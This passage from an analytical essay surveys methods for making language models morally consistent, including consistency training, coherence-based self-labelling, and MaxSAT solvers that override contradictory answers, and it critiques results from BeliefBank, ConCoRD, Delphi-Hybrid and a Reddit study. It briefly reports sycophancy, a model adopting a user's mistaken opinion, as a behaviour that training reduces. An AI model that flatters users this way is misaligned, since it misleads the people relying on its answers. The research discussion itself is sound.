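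The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on facts such as "an albatross is a bird", combined with rules about what those facts imply. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. The negation column shows how often the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its denial. The implication column shows how often it accepts what follows from its other answers. The average covers six scores, including factual accuracy.

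| Training | Negation | Implication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Facts without rules | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Negation rule | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Implication rule | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Both rules | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Training on implication alone made the model nearly perfect at implication, but it then gave a statement and its denial the same answer in almost every case. Training on negation alone made implication worse. Training one part of logical consistency evidently does not improve the whole. On a different set of facts, the model trained on both rules scored higher on average than the untrained one, but its negation score was only 0.42.

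Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can damage a model's consistency and fluency. This warning matters more in ethics than in zoology because philosophers dispute some of the rules. A developer who trains a model on axiom D teaches it never to report a genuine moral dilemma. Training on the definition that links "forbidden" to "permissible" is much safer.

### Teaching a model to repeat its own answer

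Another approach uses the model's own answers as labels. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to make models less likely to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. They asked the model a question and saved its answer. They then added a remark to the question in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its saved answer anyway.

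On factual multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure rose from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on the plain questions rose by about one percentage point for Gemma and fell by about one for Gemini.

The method should suit moral questions in which the user adds an opinion, because the answer to the question without the opinion is the obvious one to copy. Many of the reversals in earlier tests have no such plain version, as when a model's advice depends on which of two reasons the user mentions last. The developer then has to decide which answer to keep, and the wrong choice spreads the mistake to other wordings. A model trained to copy Delphi's approval of torturing a cat "if others don't see it" would also approve of doing it "in secret".

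Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a model consistently unsafe, and filtered their data to avoid this. To filter moral answers in the same way, a developer would already need to know which ones were right.

Developers can train a model to be consistent without deciding which answer is right. They ask both versions of a question many times and reward the model when the two "yes" rates are close. But a model that says "yes" to everything would get the highest reward, so the reward must also depend on the content of the answers.

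### Letting the model choose coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and let a pretrained model label a whole dataset without human answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × predictability − contradictions

To measure predictability, the researchers take each example in turn, show the model all the other labelled examples, and record the log probability it gives to the missing label. They then add up these log probabilities. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right. The number α sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

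The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck early. The developers then train the model on the finished labels. Without the rule against contradictions, a model could achieve high predictability by giving every example the same label.

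This method worked about as well as training on correct answers for questions about truthfulness and mathematics. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It did no better than chance when the "right" answer depended on a private preference for poems that mention the sun, because it can only bring out concepts the model already has.

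*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how accuracy can improve without new labels. It defines coherence as how likely the model's answers are when taken together, and shows that the most coherent answers are also those that take the least information to describe, given what the model learned in pretraining. Preferring them protects against fitting accidental features of a few labels, but it also ties the answers to the pretraining text. If a prejudice is common there, labels that express it could be highly coherent.

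Alizadeh and colleagues applied Internal Coherence Maximization to moral questions, using four open models and 2,024 statements from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data. The method's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model, including Llama-3.1-8B, which was barely better than chance without the method. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday scenarios from ETHICS, but only from 52% to 60% on comparisons of which outcome was more pleasant.

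These figures measure agreement with people, and the study does not report how often the answers contradicted each other. The rule against contradictions probably contributed little to the gains. The Norm Bank contains roughly 478,000 statements, nearly all of them in opposed pairs. If the researchers drew their statements from it individually, the sample would contain only about four complete pairs, so almost all the improvement must have come from predictability.

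Another of their tests used 8,094 statements that people of various groups have various human rights. The method mislabelled 4.1% of them, compared with about 12% for the pretrained models and 10% for their chatbot versions. But every statement should be labelled "true", so a model that always answered "true" would make no errors. Predictability alone favours that labelling, so the result is weak evidence of better moral judgement.

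### Training on dilemmas from novels

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a model on moral dilemmas and tested both its consistency and its judgement (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026). They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that either duty in each dilemma could be met, but not both. They then asked a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue each case from five ethical standpoints, including utilitarianism and care ethics.

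Training rewarded good arguments rather than consistency. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair itself, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then favoured the answers that won most often.

The researchers tested the trained model on new questions, including the 680 ambiguous scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues used in 2023. They also tried giving the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt instead of training it.

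| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training halved how often the model reversed its answer when the options were reordered, but it did not improve the model's judgement on the other tests. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that developers can improve this kind of consistency without improving the moral judgement it is supposed to indicate. They suggest, without having tested it, that a model rewarded for firm verdicts learns to reach one from the nearest available premise, which is often the user's.

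The second row of the table also shows a problem of consistency, although the researchers count it as one of validity. If a model tells each party to a quarrel that they are in the right, its two verdicts usually cannot both be true. Training made the model less sensitive to the order of options but barely reduced this inconsistency. The model also became less consistent when comparing arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the arguments' order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%.

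The four examples produced the steadiest choices of all, but measuring steadiness alone would have missed two problems. With the examples, the model accepted the user's framing more than five times as often, and it declared 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without them.

The researchers tested only one small model and ran each version of the training once. Its score on the fables fell by a modest three points, and the task of matching fables to their morals tests reading as well as ethics. The results give developers a reason to test judgement separately from consistency, but they do not show that making a model consistent damages its judgement.

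### Whether consistent models are better at philosophy

Training for consistency would be more attractive if consistent models also tended to reason well. People disagree about the answers to philosophical questions, but they often agree about which answers have to match, and a computer can easily generate and check questions whose answers should match. Oesterheld ran a small experiment to test whether consistency could be a useful training reward.

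The models rated critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics, and Oesterheld measured their competence by comparing their rankings with reference ratings. To measure consistency, he lightly reworded critiques to make 398 new ones and compared each one's average rating with that of its original, with 20 to 40 ratings per version. A positive correlation between the two measures means that models with more consistent ratings also made fewer ranking errors.

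| What varied | Number compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 32, after removing one outlier | 0.38 |
| The prompt and temperature, for GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 |
| The prompt and temperature, for Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 |

The removed model was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the first correlation to 0.19, which could easily be due to chance, though the rank correlation hardly changes. General ability may also explain much of the link between consistency and accuracy across models, since more capable models could be better at both. However, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

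The comparison of prompts is more relevant to training because the model stays the same. A correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in competence. If both measures follow a bell curve, the most consistent of the 116 settings for GPT-5 Nano should be about 0.6 standard deviations better than average at the task, whereas the best setting would be about 2.5 better. Measurement error was large and tends to weaken correlations, so the true link may be stronger. For Haiku 3, choosing the most consistent setting would have barely improved competence.

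Consistency therefore looks like a weak signal, though one that is easy to measure. It may be useful for choosing between prompts or as a small part of a reward, but it would be risky as the main target. Oesterheld measured models that nobody had trained to be consistent on this test, and a correlation found among them may disappear once training rewards the consistency score itself. A model could raise that score by reasoning more carefully, but also by giving more extreme ratings.

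Developers who want to train for consistency can leave some constraints out of the training and test the model on them afterwards. For example, they might train a model to make its answers to "forbidden?" and "permissible?" agree, then test whether its answers to "obligatory?" also fit, using wordings it has not seen. They should also check its verdicts on cases that hardly anyone disputes. If the model becomes more consistent on the constraints left out of training and those verdicts stay right, the training has probably done more than teach it to pass a consistency test.

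## Removing contradictions after the model has answered

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. They collect its answers to related questions, and a separate program overrides some of them so that the rest are consistent. This needs no retraining, so it works even with commercial models that outsiders cannot modify. But the program must choose which of the contradictory answers to override, and most systems base this choice on the model's confidence in each answer.

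### Overriding the least confidence

Suppose an ethics model judges Ben's lie to Ann about her haircut. It answers "yes" to "obligatory?" with 70% confidence, "yes" to "forbidden?" with 60% and "yes" to "permissible?" with 55%. A program can correct these answers as follows:

1. Turn each confidence p into a weight, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the cost of overriding that answer. The weights here are 0.85, 0.41 and 0.20. An answer with 50% confidence would cost nothing to override.
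2. State the constraints. An act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden, and no act is both obligatory and forbidden (axiom D).
3. Find the combinations of answers that obey the constraints. Three of the eight do.
4. Return the combination with the lowest total cost.

| Consistent set | Answers overridden | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie is obligatory, and so permissible | "Forbidden" | 0.41 | 51% |
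| The lie is forbidden | "Obligatory" and "permissible" | 1.05 | 27% |
| The lie is optional | "Obligatory" and "forbidden" | 1.25 | 22% |

The program therefore overrides "forbidden" and concludes that Ben must lie. Computer scientists call this kind of problem weighted MaxSAT. The goal is to mark each claim true or false so that every strict rule holds and the total weight of the overridden claims is as small as possible. A person can solve it by hand for three answers, but developers use software called a solver for thousands of linked answers.

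The last column shows how likely each set is if the confidences are accurate, the errors are independent and one of the three sets is correct. The winning set is only slightly more likely than not to be the correct one.

The result also depends on choices unrelated to Ben's case, such as whether to include axiom D, a disputed principle of deontic logic. With the axiom, the program's answer is that Ben should lie. Without it, the repair with the smallest penalty (0.20) overrides "permissible" and leaves both "obligatory" and "forbidden". This is a moral dilemma, in which Ben does wrong whether or not he lies.

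The formula for the weights can matter just as much. Suppose the confidences were 95% for "forbidden" and 60% for each of the other two. With log-odds weights, "forbidden" would have a weight of 2.94 and the other two a total of 0.81, so the program would label the lie forbidden. If the program used the confidences themselves as weights, "forbidden" would have 0.95 and the other two a total of 1.20, so it would label the lie required.

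Asking the same question several times can also change the verdict. If the tester in the original example had asked "forbidden?" in three wordings and got "yes" with 60% confidence each time, the penalty for overriding those answers would be 1.22, compared with 1.05 for overriding the other two. The program would then label the lie forbidden, even though the model's answers contained no new reason against it.

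### Where the method came from

Researchers developed the method for factual questions. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model called Macaw whether simple statements about 85 animals and plants were true. They stored its answers in a memory and linked them with 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The constraints also had weights, so the solver could break one if obeying it would override too many confident answers.

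Macaw labelled about 98% of the true statements as true, but it did the same for many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom". It also labelled a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver correctly rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. Overall, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, rose from 69.3 to 85.8.

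Part of the gain in accuracy came from how the statements were labelled. Kassner and colleagues labelled some by hand and derived the other labels using the same constraints, so answers that obeyed the constraints were more likely to count as correct.

The solver also made mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Each of those two answers was weak evidence that a rat is a cat, and together they led the solver to overturn the correct one. A solver could make the same mistake with moral judgements if several weak signs that a remark was rude added up to a verdict that it was cruel.

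*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that removes the need to write constraints by hand. It uses a second language model to estimate which answers imply or contradict each other. In the paper's example, the first model's most likely answer for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The second model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the first model's next most likely answer. The log-odds weights in the example about Ben also come from ConCoRD.

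On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of one version of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. Using the hand-written constraints instead gave slightly higher consistency (0.934) but a lower F1 score (0.862).

ConCoRD has a setting that controls how much weight it gives the model's own answers relative to consistency. Mitchell and colleagues found that this setting needed careful tuning, which they did using questions with known answers. Developers of an ethics model have comparable answers only for cases that hardly anyone disputes.

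A second model that estimates the constraints might treat "obligatory" and "forbidden" as contradictory simply because they usually are in its training text, which would impose axiom D without anyone having decided to. ConCoRD also compares statements only in pairs, but "Ben made a promise", "If he made one, he must keep it" and "Ben need not help" are inconsistent only when all three are taken together. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) sketches how to rate groups of three or more claims, but warns that common ways of preparing such ratings for a solver distort the weights.

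Later systems have kept the general approach. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated premises, also turns a second model's probabilities into MaxSAT weights. In one example, a probability of 0.668 that leaving an office contradicts being there becomes a weight of 66, so the weights are based on the probabilities, not the log-odds. *FactCorrector* (2026) corrects long factual answers by probabilistic inference over a network of linked claims, which can give a probability for each claim. In Ben's case, these would be 51% for "obligatory", 73% for "permissible" and 27% for "forbidden". A user who saw those figures would know how weak the case for lying was.

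### Delphi-Hybrid

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to moral judgements in Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's verdicts with written moral rules. Given an act such as "shooting a bear to save your child", the system works as follows:

1. GPT-3 paraphrases the description, and a parser splits it into parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the original description, the paraphrases and the parts as positive, neutral or negative.
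3. COMET, a model trained on common-sense knowledge, infers what might surround the act, such as the person's motives and what happens next. The system counts morally important terms in these inferences.
4. Written rules turn those counts into further judgements. One rule says that killing is probably neutral if the act suggests protecting life more strongly than it suggests killing.
5. The system links every pair of judgements that conflict. The result is a network that the researchers call a moral constraint graph.
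6. A solver decides which judgements to keep, and a majority vote among those gives the final verdict.

The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. His ten rules cover acts such as killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. Jiang and colleagues chose them to show that the method was feasible. They do not endorse the rules, and they say that developers could use others.

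For "mass genocide for greater good", the graph includes Delphi's positive judgement of "achieve a greater good", its negative judgement of "mass genocide", and negative judgements from rules such as "do not kill". The final verdict is negative, and a user can trace which judgements produced it.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries that people sent to Delphi's website, but 2.0% less accurate on examples from the Norm Bank. Accuracy here means agreement with human annotators. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether Delphi-Hybrid contradicts itself less often than Delphi across different questions, and Delphi-Hybrid's solver processes only one act at a time.

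The solver may not even remove every contradiction about that one act. According to the published formula, it maximises:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps judgement i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight of that judgement. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the solver drops at least one of the two judgements. Delphi's judgements of the original description and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its judgements of the parts and the judgements from the written rules have a weight of 1.

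Suppose Delphi rates the act neutral but rates a paraphrase of it negative, and neither judgement conflicts with anything else. Keeping both scores 3 + 3 = 6, while dropping one scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the solver keeps both. Dropping a judgement with a weight of 3 raises the score only if that judgement conflicts with at least four others that the solver keeps. Developers could prevent the solver from keeping contradictions by making the constraints strict, as in the example about Ben.

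The final vote has a weakness too. The system can apply one principle in several ways, for instance to the whole act and to one of its parts, and each application adds a judgement to the graph. "Do not kill" may therefore get more votes than another principle because of how an engineer programmed it.

### Six hundred quarrels from Reddit

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a MaxSAT solver to combine many people's judgements instead of correcting one model's answers. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The comment with the most net upvotes after 18 hours determines the official verdict. The researchers selected 600 posts that sharply divided commenters.

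GPT-5.1 read the comments and extracted four yes-or-no claims from each: whether the person did harm, meant to, showed empathy and apologised. It also scored the quality of each comment from 1 to 5 in five respects. Claims about harm and intent received this weight:

weight = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

Claims about empathy and apology used scores for ethical principle and fairness in place of justification and deliberation. The solver then chose true or false for each of the four claims, overriding as little weight as possible, and fixed rules turned its choices into a verdict:

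| Solver's choices | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No harm | The person is not at fault |
| Intentional harm | The person is at fault |
| Accidental harm, with empathy or an apology | Nobody is at fault |
| Accidental harm, with neither | Everyone is at fault |

This procedure changed the official verdict in 372 of the 600 cases (62%), most often from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues attribute the result partly to the solver's enforcement of logical coherence, but their algorithm has no rule linking harm, intent, empathy and apology, and they confirm that they added no strict constraints. Every combination of the four is therefore allowed, so the solver takes a simple weighted vote on each claim, choosing whichever side has more total weight.

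Their own illustration shows this. They write that the solver would side with one expert whose comment has a weight of 50 against ten "trolls" with weights of 5 each. But the trolls' weights also add up to 50, so the result would be a tie.

A real constraint would connect the claims. Suppose "intent" means that the person did harm deliberately, so it implies harm. If "no harm" leads by 5 points and "intent" leads by 20, voting on each claim separately accepts both, and the fixed rules give the verdict "not at fault". With the constraint, the solver would reject "no harm" because it has the smaller lead, and the verdict would be "at fault".

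Separate votes can also produce a verdict that few commenters would accept. For example, three comments of equal weight might describe deliberate harm, accidental harm by someone who showed empathy, and a deliberate act that did no harm. Two of the three describe harm and two describe intent, so the verdict is "at fault", although the rules would give that verdict for only one of the comments. The discursive dilemma, in which consistent people produce inconsistent majorities, arises in the same way.

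A weighted vote could still improve on counting upvotes. Reviewers who did not know Reddit's verdicts agreed with the new ones in 43 of 50 cases (86%). If 62% of those verdicts had changed, as in the full set, the reviewers must have agreed with at least 24 of the 31 changes. However, the sample is small, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers were fairly homogeneous and that only one person reviewed each post. They say that reviewers did not see the solver's four choices, but they do not say whether reviewers saw its verdict, which might have influenced them.

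Any improvement probably came from the weights and the fixed rules rather than from the solver. GPT-5.1 judged which comments were fair and principled, so its moral leanings may have influenced the results. The researchers decided that an apology cannot excuse deliberate harm.

### Calculating verdicts from reasons

Another approach avoids contradictions by calculating every verdict from one set of reasons. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit represent a choice as a list of options, with weighted reasons for and against each. The options with the highest net weight are permissible and all others are forbidden. If only one option is permissible, it is required. The system cannot label an option both forbidden and permissible, because both labels depend on the same totals.

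In one example, you promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is watching. The promise counts 2 and your pleasure in the cake counts 2, so eating it scores 4. Your niece's hunger counts 3 in favour of giving her the cake and her pleasure counts 2, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against. Giving it to her therefore scores only 2, so you must eat the cake yourself.

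Then your mother releases you from the promise, which reduces its weight to zero, and your niece turns out to be sorry, which reduces the weight of the theft to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 4, so you must give it away. The system can identify exactly which facts changed the verdict.

Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights from cases with known verdicts. With 50 relevant considerations and 200 training cases, their program judged about 90% of new cases correctly. But they generated all the cases from a model of the same kind, so the experiment shows only that the program can recover the weights if morality works this way. People must also supply the list of considerations and how each affects the others.

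The approach excludes moral dilemmas by definition. If two options tie for the highest score, both are permissible, however terrible they are. Under this system, the mother in *Sophie's Choice* would do nothing wrong whichever child she chose to save.

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Logic-Explainer, a system that checks a model's explanations instead of its verdicts. GPT-3.5 explains which moral norm an act violates and translates the explanation into a formal language. A solver then tries to prove the violation from the explanation and moral rules that the researchers wrote. If the solver fails or proves a different violation, the system discards the premises that the proof did not use and prompts GPT-3.5 for the missing ones.

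After up to three rounds, the solver could prove the stated violation from 65.1% of explanations on easier cases and 55.2% on harder ones, compared with 22.9% and 10.3% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. An explanation can follow logically from its premises and still name the wrong norm, and the model became only slightly better at identifying the right one. Its average scores were about 58 out of 100, compared with 54 for step-by-step prompting and 84 for people.

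Some of the proofs also rely on loose inferences. To show that crushing a frog violates the norm of care, the solver links "pushing force" to "physical harm" because the two phrases have similar meanings. But a pushing force can be harmless, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot reason precisely about moral dilemmas.

### Confidence is not a moral reason

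Solvers can find consistent sets of answers, but usually several sets are consistent, and logic alone does not favour any of them. Most of these systems use the model's confidence to choose between them, but that confidence can reflect how often a view appeared in the training data or a bias towards the word "yes", neither of which is a reason to think that an act is right.

A model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society might hold that slavery is permissible (95% confidence), that slaves are people (90%) and that it is wrong to own people (80%). These claims are inconsistent, and their weights are 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39. A weighted MaxSAT solver would override the claim with the lowest weight, so the corrected model would hold that it is fine to own people. An abolitionist could resolve the same contradiction by concluding that slavery is wrong.

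People who use reflective equilibrium may give up a judgement they were very sure of if they find a good enough argument against it. A solver can do this only if the argument is already among its claims and has enough weight. The number of claims matters too, because ten weak statements in favour of slavery could outweigh one strong statement against it.

The best defence of using confidence is that it can be evidence for a moral claim, even though it is not a reason for it. Rawls counted only judgements about which the judge felt certain, presumably because people make more mistakes when they are unsure. If a model's confident verdicts are also right more often than its hesitant ones, then it makes sense to override the hesitant ones, and the consistent set that overrides the least total confidence is the one most likely to be right. Confidence seems to have helped in this way on factual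 questions.

This defence works reasonably well for errors on uncontroversial cases, such as Delphi's approval of torturing a cat "if others don't see it". It is much weaker when the same prejudice runs through the training data. Researchers can check a moral model's confidence against human verdicts, but if most of those verdicts are wrong in the same way, the check will not reveal the error.

Jiang and colleagues note that a system can output the moral constraint graph itself when nobody needs a single verdict. Ben could then see that the model's answers conflict and that the case for lying is weak, and decide for himself. This would suit someone seeking advice better than a company that needs an automatic decision on every post.

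### Whose theory it would be

Answers corrected in this way might not express the model's own moral theory. Kassner and colleagues credit the improved beliefs to the whole system, including the memory and the solver, not to the language model inside it. In a system that makes moral judgements, the results also depend on the people who wrote the rules, set the weights and supplied the training labels.

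These methods depend on their rule-writers to varying degrees. The rule that "forbidden" and "permissible" exclude each other adds no moral content, because it follows from what the words mean. Gert's principles add a good deal. Olson and Forbus, in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, go further, using fixed moral axioms to protect a system from people who try to teach it bad norms, while still letting it learn conventions. That may be a good safeguard, but if an axiom stops the system from learning that hitting people is fine, the credit for that judgement belongs mainly to whoever wrote the axiom.

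Developers could test this by replacing the rules. If a system's verdicts change from broadly Gertian to broadly utilitarian when its rules do, the theory came from the rules. If most verdicts stay the same under several reasonable sets of rules and weights, they depend mainly on the model. Delphi-Hybrid would probably be closer to the second case, since its rules have low weights and changed its accuracy only modestly, but Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

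A defender can reply that a rule can become one's own, just as a view absorbed from other people can. A judge, for example, can make a statute someone else wrote part of a coherent body of law. Similarly, a moral theory could belong to the combined system of model, rules and solver if the parts work together whenever the system makes a judgement and the rules explain its verdicts.

This is a good reply, but it requires more integration than most of these systems have. A person who adopts a principle usually starts to see new cases differently. Delphi-Hybrid's rules can override Delphi's judgement of one act, but Delphi will make the same mistake the next time someone asks. BeliefBank comes closer, because it stores corrected answers and can give them to Macaw as context for later questions. For example, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when given the information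 that a swallow is not a fish. Supplying relevant earlier answers raised consistency from 72.5% to 81.0% even without the solver. An ethics model that used its corrected judgements in this way, and could state the principles behind them, would have a better claim to a theory of its own.
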